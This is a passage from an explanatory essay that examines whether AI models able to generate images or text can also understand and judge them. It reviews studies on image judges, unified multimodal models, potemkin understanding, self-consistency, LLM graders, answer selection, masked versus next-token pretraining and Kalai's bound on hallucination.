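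To allow for this, the final version of the formula has two models, one for *g* and one for *u*, and a footnote explains that they need not be the same. This changes the hypothesis from a claim about a single model that can produce without understanding to a claim about a field in which the best image generators were ahead of the best models that interpret images, relative to people. Both claims could be true, but only the first would be a paradox, because it isn't surprising that separate models differ in ability.

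For each of four collections of captions, the researchers took 100 captions and counted Midjourney as successful if at least one of its four pictures matched. CLIP, OpenCLIP and people then chose between a correct picture and a wrong one:

| Captions | Midjourney draws a match | CLIP chooses correctly | OpenCLIP chooses correctly | People choose correctly | OpenCLIP, hard negatives | People, hard negatives |
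|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (ordinary photographs) | 85.0% | 85.6% | 81.7% | 92.9% | 63.5% | 85.7% |
| PaintSkill (counts and positions) | 80.4% | 82.0% | 85.3% | 99.3% | 70.8% | 98.6% |
| T2ICompBench (combined attributes) | 71.2% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 97.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| DrawBench (rare words, difficult requests) | 62.6% | 78.6% | 84.5% | 100% | 69.1% | 100% |

The easy negatives were good pictures for some other caption, and OpenCLIP got essentially all of these right. The hard negatives were pictures that Midjourney had generated for the same caption but with a mistake, such as the wrong number of objects, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on these fell to about 69%. Guessing between two pictures would score 50%, so someone who knew the answer 38% of the time and guessed the rest would also score 69%.

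These judges did worse than people, and much worse on the hard pairs. But CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, which is almost the same task as the test. Because its training directly rewarded this kind of judgment, its failures can't be blamed on an objective that rewards only production.

In the interrogative tests, Midjourney drew pictures for 100 captions, and the judges answered 1,871 questions about them. People were right 96% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection. BLIP-2 scored 85% to 91%, BingChat 80% to 87% and Bard 56% to 74%. The two chatbots sometimes refused to discuss pictures with people in them, and their scores exclude those cases. West and colleagues were surprised that BLIP-2, the simpler model, beat both chatbots. In one odd mistake, a system shown a blue pizza said it wasn't a pizza and explained what a pizza is.

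Again there is no human production score, because West and colleagues didn't ask anyone to draw. They assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's stylistic quality. They were surely right about style, but Midjourney's score measured whether the picture matched the caption, and the captions included "A photo of 3 fire hydrants" and "A sheep on the left of a lamp". A child could draw the sheep on the correct side of the lamp. People might well have beaten Midjourney on that measure, in which case the "if" part of the hypothesis would not have been met.

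### Image models that can read

All of these systems are now several generations old. Developers have since built unified multimodal models, which both read and generate pictures, so researchers can test both abilities in one system. Most of the evidence so far shows that these models understand pictures better than they generate them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. A question might concern the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, for example, and ask the model either to name him or to generate a photo of him. Another type shows three ducks and two birds and asks for the numbers to be swapped. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers in words and in pictures:

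| Model | World knowledge (words / picture) | Counting (words / picture) | Following instructions (words / picture) | Reasoning (words / picture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 88.2 / 58.5 | 17.0 / 8.4 | 59.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 5.4 |
| Emu3.5 | 60.1 / 58.3 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 76.9 / 35.7 | 11.0 / 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 / 62.6 | 19.0 / 1.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 61.3 / 30.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 / 68.0 | 25.0 / 10.0 | 95.7 / 90.4 | 73.0 / 56.1 |

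The models usually do better in words than in pictures, often by a lot. The exceptions are Bagel and Gemini on following instructions, where both edited a picture more reliably than they described the result. The last row may combine two models, because elsewhere Wang and colleagues pair GPT-Image-1's pictures with text from GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. GPT-5-mini also did the grading, and it agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample of 200.

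Naming a novelist and drawing one are both forms of production, not judgment, so the table mainly shows that these models write better than they draw. *UniCorn* (2026) bears more directly on judging. It reports that unified models can often recognize and criticize the errors in a picture yet fail to generate the same scene correctly. The paper compares this to conduction aphasia, a disorder in which people understand speech but have trouble repeating it, and proposes using the model's own criticism to train its drawing.

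The data from Wang and colleagues also allow a rough check of the neglected half of the hypothesis, that production doesn't depend on understanding. Gemini answered 30.5% of the reasoning questions correctly with a picture, but only 12.8% correctly both with a picture and in writing, so its written answer was wrong for more than half of the questions it drew correctly. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect it to get about 18.7% right in both forms, so these results don't suggest that drawing the answer required being able to state it. This is weak evidence, though, because the same results give another model, UniPic2, a higher score for getting both forms right than for getting the picture right, which is impossible.

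A training experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Wang and colleagues used about 100 items to teach three unified models false facts, such as that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. They trained some copies only on reading pictures and others only on generating them. Each kind of training greatly changed the ability it targeted but had almost no effect on the other. True but unfamiliar facts transferred only a little. So a unified model can hold separate versions of a fact for reading and generating pictures, and it is realistically possible that production in these systems doesn't depend on understanding.

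### Knowing but not drawing

*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 image models on 510 tasks with rules invented for the test. One rule made a plain blue square mean "remove this object", and another made an object's weight depend on its color. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 57 out of 100 overall, and Bagel scored 27. Nano Banana Pro's pictures still looked good, scoring above 90 for appearance on all five types of task, but its scores for following the rule ranged from 35 to 77.

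This resembles the paradox, in which polished output comes with a poor grasp of the point. To find out whether the models had misunderstood the rules, An and colleagues turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions about what the finished picture should look like, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Models often chose the right answer but still failed to draw it. An and colleagues call this a "know-but-cannot-draw" phenomenon.

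*GENIUS* is inconsistent about the cause, though. Its abstract cites limited comprehension of the context, while its discussion of the multiple-choice results cites execution. There is evidence for each. When the researchers added human-written hints, Nano Banana Pro improved a lot, which suggests that it hadn't fully understood the rules. Bagel improved much less, which suggests that it couldn't draw the answer even with help. Multiple choice is also a lenient test of comprehension, because a model might recognize the right description among four without having worked out enough detail to draw it.

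One explanation for failures of execution is the way developers assemble these systems. Many unified models join a strong language model to a separate image generator through a narrow connection. *GIR-Bench* (2025) argues that the reasoning happens mostly in the language model and that too little of it reaches the generator. In one of its examples, a model could draw the Charging Bull statue when the prompt named it, but not when it had to identify the statue from a description. If this is the main cause, the gap between understanding and drawing comes from how a particular generation of models was built, and we can learn little from it about what any training objective can teach.

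Emu3.5 is one of the models that break pictures into tokens, much as language models do with text. It was nearly as good at drawing facts about the world as at stating them, but it had one of the widest gaps in the table above on following instructions. Results from one model aren't enough to show whether a shared format narrows the gap between the two abilities.

Production can also help understanding. In *Reversing the Flow*, Tong, Chang and colleagues (2026) had Bagel generate an edited version of a picture before answering a question about it. The edit might sharpen a blurred area, extend the scene beyond the frame or add guide lines. Bagel answered more accurately with the extra picture across 12 benchmarks. The gains depended on the quality of the generated picture and on a suitable instruction from people or another model. Without such an instruction, unified models often drew plausible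 pictures that didn't help with the question. Tong and colleagues also remark that further training on generating images often weakens a model's understanding. If that holds up, it would fit the causal reading, but it is a comment on the field and not one of their results.

None of these newer studies matched models with people who draw equally well, so they don't directly test West and colleagues' formula. But they reverse the impression that the 2023 experiments left, because they describe image models that, like most people, can tell what a picture should look like but can't draw it.

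### Understanding without human mistakes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) define understanding differently in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a set of questions that nobody with a misconception could answer correctly. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but still misapplies the concept has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

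West and colleagues ask whether a model's understanding is as good as its production. Mancoridis and colleagues ask whether a model that shows understanding in one way is guaranteed to show it in others, as they believe people are. They treat production as one way to show understanding, not as its opposite.

One study used definitions as its initial test of understanding. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. The reported failure rates, or potemkin rates, were 0.55 for identifying examples of a concept, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but then fail to write a poem that followed it.

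The first of these figures is on a different scale, so comparing them doesn't show that models judge worse than they write. Since guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean chance. The actual error rate for verdicts was about 27%, lower than the 40% for writing examples. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. The doubling is a reasonable way to allow for guessing, but it means we can't tell from the paper which of the two abilities is weaker.

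As in the 2023 study, the claim about people is largely an assumption. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people who could define the concepts. They argue from examples that such people wouldn't make the models' mistakes. This is convincing for rhyme schemes but less so for game theory, because plenty of students can recite the definition of a Pareto optimum and still fail to find one.

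The LessWrong post is more impressed by another of their measures, incoherence, which needs no assumption about people at all.

 

To measure incoherence, Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed it the text and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. The average over nine models was 11%, and the rate for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, was below 2%. A contradiction means the model made at least one mistake, but the score doesn't show whether the mistake was in the writing or in the verdict. It also misses any case in which both were wrong.

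## Can models that answer a question also grade the answers?

When a model contradicts itself, researchers can use questions with known answers to find out whether its answer or its verdict was wrong. They score the model on answering the questions, then on grading answers to them. Several teams have done this since 2023, mostly with trivia and school mathematics. Their conclusions differ, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a good score for a grader.

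### Agreeing with oneself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) opened *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* with this example and measured how often a model's judgments agree with its own answers. A model that approved everything would score 100% on a simple version of this measure, so Li and colleagues had the model write wrong answers as well as right ones, or choose between two texts in random order. A model that ignored the content would then score about 50%.

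GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time, GPT-3.5 79%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60%. The averages hide a wide range. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia but only 62% on a puzzle that asks for a change to one number in a sum, such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109, to reach a new total, such as 52. (Replacing the 4 with a 1 does it.)

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B, without human labels, on the cases where its answers and verdicts agreed. Its consistency rose to 93%, its answers improved by about 16%, and its verdicts improved by about 6%. This training was ordinary next-token prediction on text the model wrote and a filter selected. So next-token prediction can improve a model's verdicts, given suitable text.

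Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, brought this line of work up to date with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In almost 4,000 trials covering 491 concepts, a model wrote something with a specified property and then judged whether the text had it. To compare tests with different odds of agreeing by luck, they rescaled the results:

$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

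On this scale, 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the models wrote an example of a concept and then judged whether it fit, they averaged 0.89, which corresponds to about 94% raw agreement. They averaged only 0.40 when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. On this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with standard errors of about 0.15.

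Consistent models aren't necessarily more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig also used a set of physician-confirmed medical errors. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of these errors, even after controlling for their scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036), though the comparison covered only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict errors on that concept (p = 0.66). A model that tends to approve whatever it reads will also look consistent on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from a stable grasp of the concepts.

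Repeating a verdict is even easier for a model. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models repeated their ratings 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. The paper measures agreement with people separately, because a model can give the same wrong rating every time.

### The grader that approves everything

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy directly, using 905 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with known answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered the questions and then graded one another's answers, along with those of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. The graders didn't see the answer key. Each wrote its own marking scheme and labeled answers "correct", "incorrect", "partially correct" or "I don't know". When a grader chose "partially correct", the researchers asked it again for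 a plain verdict. They also marked all the answers by hand.

Oh and colleagues conclude that models are worse at evaluating answers than at generating them. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but graded the other models' answers correctly only 80% of the time on average. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, which scored 79% for answering and 62% for grading. But PaLM-2 scored higher for grading (70%) than for answering (66%).

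However, a grader can score well without reading anything. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, so calling every one of its answers "correct" is right 88% of the time. Here are the real graders next to that trivial one:

| Grader | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's answers | PaLM-2's answers | Vicuna's answers | Average | Trivial grader's average on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
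| GPT-3.5 | – | 78% | 77% | 33% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | – | 87% | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 79% | 79% | – | 52% | 70% | 71% |
| Always "correct" | 79% | 88% | 66% | 46% | – | – |

When grading GPT-4's answers, GPT-3.5 did ten points worse than the trivial grader. PaLM-2, the only model that seemed to grade better than it answered, was slightly worse than the trivial grader overall. GPT-4, which had seemed weak at grading, was the only model that did much better than the trivial grader, beating it by 16 points.

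Most of the shortfall came from Vicuna's answers. Without them, GPT-4's average rises to 87.5%, almost the same as its score for answering, and GPT-3.5's rises to 77.5%. Vicuna's answers were often wrong, and they were also messy. It sometimes replied with a list of four options, or gave an answer and then kept writing new quiz questions. The researchers accepted a right answer followed by irrelevant text, but a model might reasonably mark it down. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 scored only 33% on Vicuna's answers, when a grader who merely lacked the knowledge would score closer to 50%.

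GPT-4's 64% accuracy also slightly overstates how well it graded, because Oh and colleagues left out answers that a grader labeled "I don't know", and GPT-4 gave that label to 11.8% of Vicuna's answers. The other two graders almost never used that label, even for questions they had been unable to answer themselves.

### Questions the grader had already answered

A fairer test looks only at questions that the grader had answered correctly, where it could in principle compare the new answer with its own. Oh and colleagues counted right and wrong verdicts on these questions, which work out as follows:

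| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All verdicts correct | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 32% | 77% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 80% | 79% | 0.51 |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 16% | 78% | 0.07 |

The last column corrects for agreement by luck. *Judging the Judges* (2024) recommends it because plain percentages can make good and bad judges look alike. Scott's π uses the same rescaling as the adjusted agreement above, with the chance level set to *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the average of the shares that the people and the model marked correct. The three graders look about equally good on plain accuracy. But PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers, and its verdicts were barely better than luck. (Oh and colleagues put accuracy on these questions at 80–90%, a little above what their counts imply, so the second decimal place of π shouldn't be taken seriously.)

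This is better evidence for the paradox than the averages are. GPT-4 had answered all these questions correctly, yet it misjudged about a fifth of the answers it graded. It also failed to mark 7.7% of its own answers as correct. A model that can produce an answer doesn't always use it when grading.

In the reverse case, the grader had answered a question wrongly and another model had answered it correctly. GPT-3.5 accepted the correct answer 73% of the time, GPT-4 78% and PaLM-2 89%. Oh and colleagues treat this as unfaithful grading, because the model gave a correct verdict on something it apparently didn't know. But people often recognize answers they can't recall. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia can still recognize "Canberra". PaLM-2's rate also has a simpler explanation, since it accepted nearly every answer it graded.

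### Are better producers better judges?

Developers often pick the model that writes the best answers to be the judge. This makes sense only if models that write better answers also judge better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models both as writers and as judges. To rank them as writers, they had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of one fixed older model. The 15 models then judged the same pairs of answers and were ranked by how often their verdicts matched GPT-4o's.

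The two rankings were similar. Their correlation was 0.84 on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, which is more technical. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) These figures leave out more than half of the pairs, because GPT-4o's verdict on them changed when the answers were swapped. With those pairs included, the correlations fall to 0.74 and 0.79.

GPT-4o set the standard for both roles, so a model with similar preferences would do well in both. Shared preferences can only partly explain the result, because Liu and colleagues also compared the models with human votes. They ranked 23 models by agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with one based on votes by human users. A model's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts therefore predicts fairly well how much people will like its writing.

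The link between writing well and judging well has exceptions. GPT-4o rated Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 32B as almost equally good writers, but they scored 6 and 26 as judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The link is also weaker for some kinds of judging. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that models' skill at judging safety had average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 with their general and multilingual knowledge, but no significant link with how well they followed instructions.

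These results count against the idea that the two abilities develop separately as models improve, but they don't show whether models are worse at judging answers than at producing them. The correlation would be 1 even if every model were far worse at judging, as long as the models ranked in the same order on both abilities.

The picture changes when we look at individual questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then grade answers from three weaker models. At first sight, having the answer made a huge difference. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 as a grader on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. (The score, F1, combines the share of its approvals that were deserved with the share of right answers it approved.)

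But questions that are easy for the judge are usually easy for the other models too, so most of the answers it grades there are right. A judge inclined to approve will then look good. The judges were inclined to approve, and the share of answers they called correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. To remove this effect, Lin, Wei and colleagues calculated a partial correlation:

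$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

For each question, *G* is 1 if the judge answered it correctly, *J* is 1 if its verdict was correct, and *A* is 1 if the answer it graded was correct. Each *r* on the right is the ordinary correlation between two of these variables. The result estimates how strongly answering correctly and judging correctly are correlated when the correctness of the graded answer is held fixed. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 reported combinations of model and task, and below 0.5 in all of them.

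They conclude that judging is largely independent of answering. To me, that seems too strong for these numbers, because two yes-or-no measures often can't reach a correlation of 1.

For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and judges 80% correctly, the highest possible correlation between answering and judging correctly is 0.67. A judge whose own answer is wrong can also correctly reject a different wrong answer, which weakens the correlation further. Still, the results show that judges often fail to use answers they could work out themselves. When Lin, Wei and colleagues put the judge's own earlier answer in the prompt, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, this also improved the verdicts of models that answered more than half of the questions correctly.

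Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found the same weakness when models chose the better of two answers. On problems they could solve, models chose wrongly 15% to 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers supplied the true answer, all the models chose correctly about 95% of the time, so they can easily compare an answer with a known solution. Sun and colleagues trace the errors to a drop in problem-solving during evaluation, when models fail to find solutions they would have found if asked for them.

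### Choosing among one's own answers

If a model could pick out its best attempts, it could improve without outside help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models on four tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended requests (MT-Bench). Each model wrote several answers to a question. Its production score was the average score of an answer drawn at random from the set. It then saw the whole set and chose the best one, and the average score of its choices measured its discrimination. The measure of interest is the difference:

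$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

A positive value means choosing helped. In 54 of 56 tests, Jiang and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. (The count seems to include one test they didn't run, GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench.) Both exceptions were on trivia, where LLaMA-2 70B gained 3.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. The average change was −0.8 points on mathematics, −1.0 on trivia and almost zero on the other two tasks.

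Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was "choosing doesn't help", which they would reject only if the data gave strong enough evidence against it. Their test may be too weak to detect a small gain, so failing to reject the hypothesis isn't evidence that the gain is zero. On mathematics, LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points with a p-value of 0.12. This implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, so only a gain of more than about 3 points would have been significant.

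Small gains can also be stronger evidence when they recur across tests. Jiang and colleagues name four of their strongest models, which took 15 tests between them, and 14 of the 15 differences were positive. If choosing had no effect, that would be as likely as getting at least 14 heads in 15 coin tosses, about 1 in 2,000. The true odds are less extreme because the tests share questions and models, and two of the 14 positive differences come from suspiciously identical trivia scores for two versions of LLaMA-3 70B. Still, the strongest models probably benefited a little from choosing.

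The averages also depend heavily on a few weak results. LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia when it chose among candidate answers. Without that model, the average change on trivia would be slightly positive. Picking at random would have kept its score near 37%, so LLaMA-2 7B must have picked worse answers more often than chance or failed to follow the format. When a reply didn't name a valid option, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst candidate. They say such replies were usually under 5% of the total, too few to account for the 17-point fall.

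There is a more basic reason to expect small numbers. Choosing can matter only when the set contains both right and wrong answers. Suppose this is true for a share *m* of the questions. On those questions, let *c* be the average share of candidates that are right, and let *a* be how often the model chooses a right one. Then

$$\text{DG-DIFF} = m(a - c).$$

If 10% of questions have mixed candidates, half of those candidates are right, and the model chooses correctly 70% of the time, the gain is 2 percentage points. A model that answers nearly everything correctly, or repeats the same mistake in every attempt, has almost nothing to gain however well it judges. Under this formula, a DG-DIFF of zero means that the model's choices are no better than random picks, not that it judges as well as it produces, as the name might suggest.

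Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the similarity of the candidates matters. For trivia, they replaced the wrong candidates with correct answers to other questions, and for mathematics they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. DG-DIFF rose on both tasks, and on trivia the models became much better at choosing answers than at producing them. The models could reject obviously wrong answers, but they often couldn't tell their own plausible mistakes from their correct answers. This seriously limits self-improvement, which requires a model to catch those mistakes.

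### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Jiang and colleagues suspected that pretraining was partly responsible, since next-token prediction resembles producing an answer more than choosing one. This is the causal reading, and they tested it with two models that had learned in another way. Google pretrained Flan-T5-XXL by hiding stretches of text and having the model fill them in. Flan-UL2 learned from a mixture of such exercises. These were their results, as percentages of correct answers before and after choosing:

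| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 13.3 → 14.4 | 28.7 → 34.5 | 20.1 → 26.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 31.3 → 36.1 |

Both models gained about 5 points on trivia and on TruthfulQA, more than any of the next-token models did. Neither changed much on MT-Bench. The result fits the causal reading, but Jiang and colleagues advise caution, and the result has several other possible explanations.

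- The Flan models have a different architecture. One part of the network reads the whole question and all the candidates in both directions before another part writes the reply. The next-token models read only from left to right.
- Their pretraining text was different.
- "Flan" refers to a later stage of training on a large collection of tasks with known answers, many of which ask the model to classify something or choose an option. This is direct practice at judging.
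- Flan-T5-XXL was a weak producer, and a model with more mistakes often has more to gain from choosing.

On trivia, most of the difference in gains disappears when we compare models that produce answers about equally well. Flan-UL2 got 52.7% before choosing and gained 4.2 points, while LLaMA-2 70B, a base model, started at 53.2% and gained 3.2. The difference remains on TruthfulQA, where LLaMA-2 70B started at 28.9% and gained only half a point.

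The objectives are also more alike than the comparison suggests. Flan-T5 fills in missing stretches of text one token at a time, and it is trained to predict each token. This training doesn't label any text as correct or incorrect either. So if the Flan models did learn to judge better in pretraining, the lack of correctness labels can't explain why the other models judge worse.

If next-token pretraining caused the problem, post-training on people's preferences and other labeled data should help. On mathematics and trivia, the base version of LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 and 3.2 points from choosing, while the post-trained chat version lost 5.9 and 1.6. LLaMA-3 8B improved after post-training, from losses of 3.6 and 2.3 points to gains of 1.0 and 0.6. With so few models and such small differences, these results aren't clear evidence against either stage of training.

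### Cleaner comparisons

To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers have to train models that differ in little else. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) came close in *Seq vs Seq*. They trained pairs of models with between 17 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same recipe and the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. One model in each pair learned next-token prediction, and the other learned masked prediction, in which training hides some of the tokens, usually 30%, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides.

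The masked models were better at classification. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, a masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% and a next-token model with 400 million scored 88.2%. The next-token models were better on average at the tasks that researchers normally use to test text generators. But the masked models sometimes scored higher when those tasks involved picking an answer, as in the ARC science questions.

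Weller and colleagues made a comparison that bears closely on the causal reading. They gave a masked model with 1 billion parameters some further training on next-token prediction so that it could write, then compared it with a model trained on next-token prediction from the start. The converted model scored 37.0% on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, while the other model scored 27.0%. On school mathematics problems, which require a written solution, the converted model scored 18.9% and the other 32.0%. Masked pretraining seems to have made the model better at choosing answers but worse at writing them than next-token pretraining did.

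This is the best evidence here that the objective affects the balance between the two abilities, but it comes from one pair of small models. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the next-token model scored close to chance. Only the other model could use the words on both sides, and that difference may matter more than the loss. Choosing an exam answer is also a different task from finding errors in one's own work.

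Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models to compare the same two objectives. They then fine-tuned every model on labeled examples, letting it read in both directions. Masked pretraining usually led to better results on classifying sentences and finding answers in a passage, but the next-token models were ahead early in training and matched or beat the masked models at labeling individual words. The best results came from next-token prediction followed by masked prediction. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that next-token prediction leaves out what a judge needs. It seems to teach much of it quickly, then improve more slowly.

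These models learned from labeled examples before the tests, so the results mainly show how well pretraining prepared them to learn to judge, not how well a model judges without that extra training.

Researchers can also vary what a model practices during post-training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained copies of three models either only to solve problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The copies trained only to judge solved problems about as well as the copies trained to solve them, with much shorter written reasoning. The argument from the objective depends on the assumption that models get good at what their training rewards. Here the models trained to judge also got good at solving, which their training didn't reward directly. This suggests that the two abilities have a lot in common.

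A fairer version of the Flan test is now possible with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, in no fixed order. LLaDA 8B was trained this way from scratch. According to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), its accuracy is comparable to that of Llama 3 8B across 15 standard tasks, and *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) describes the two architectures as similar. Running Jiang and colleagues' experiment on this pair would remove the problem of weak production and reduce that of architecture, although the training text would still differ. Dream, another diffusion model, would be a poor choice because its developers started from a model already trained on next-token prediction.

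Researchers would need to ask both models for their choices. Comparing the probabilities they assign to each answer would be harder, because a diffusion model doesn't build up a text's probability one token at a time. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (2026) proposes instead measuring how well the model can reproduce a text it has just written.

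## Do a model's probabilities already contain a judgment?

Most of the experiments so far ask the model a question. An observer can instead compute a verdict from the probability the model assigns to a text. Kalai and colleagues proved an inequality that links the errors of such a judge to the errors in the model's own writing. They used it to explain why language models make things up, arguing that poor judging implies poor writing. The inequality also implies that a base model that rarely writes errors can judge to some extent, even though nobody labeled its training text.

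### The Is-It-Valid problem

Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items come from the same distribution as the training text. The other half are errors, with every error in *E* equally likely. To turn a language model into a classifier for this test, an observer calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The result is

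$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

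The proof has separate cases for the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, the model must write that error with probability above 1/|*E*|. Errors make up half the test items and are all equally likely, so each one appears in the test with probability 1/(2|*E*|). The model therefore writes each accepted error more than twice as often as the test contains it.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share *b* of the training distribution. They add *b*/2 to the classifier's error rate, since valid texts are half the test. The model also writes texts below the threshold *b* of the time, give or take δ. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output can be valid texts below the threshold, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each of these has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors, so errors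 make up at least *b* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ of the model's output. This is again twice what these texts add to the classifier's error rate, less the two corrections. Adding the two cases together gives the bound.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce its loss. A model that can make this adjustment therefore has a δ of zero at a minimum of the loss.

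### Birthdays in both directions

For each person there is one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. (Kalai and colleagues prove the same bound for questions that each have their own set of answers, so the threshold here is a probability of 1/364 for a date, given the person.)

Suppose the model has never seen the birthdays of some group of people. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing can separate the right date from a random wrong one, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is 50%. By the bound, the model's error rate is at least 99.7% minus δ. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a δ of zero and is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is almost exactly the minimum.

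A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know". But if people in the training text usually state the date, such a model would be badly calibrated, and pretraining would push it toward naming dates. Kalai and colleagues use the number of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many others don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

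To go the other way, rearrange the inequality:

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right).$$

If a model gets 5% of birthdays wrong when it writes them, the classifier misjudges at most about 2.6% plus δ/2 of the test items, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model that writes accurately must also have some ability to judge. This rules out the simplest version of the argument from the objective, that a model can't learn to judge from text without labels.

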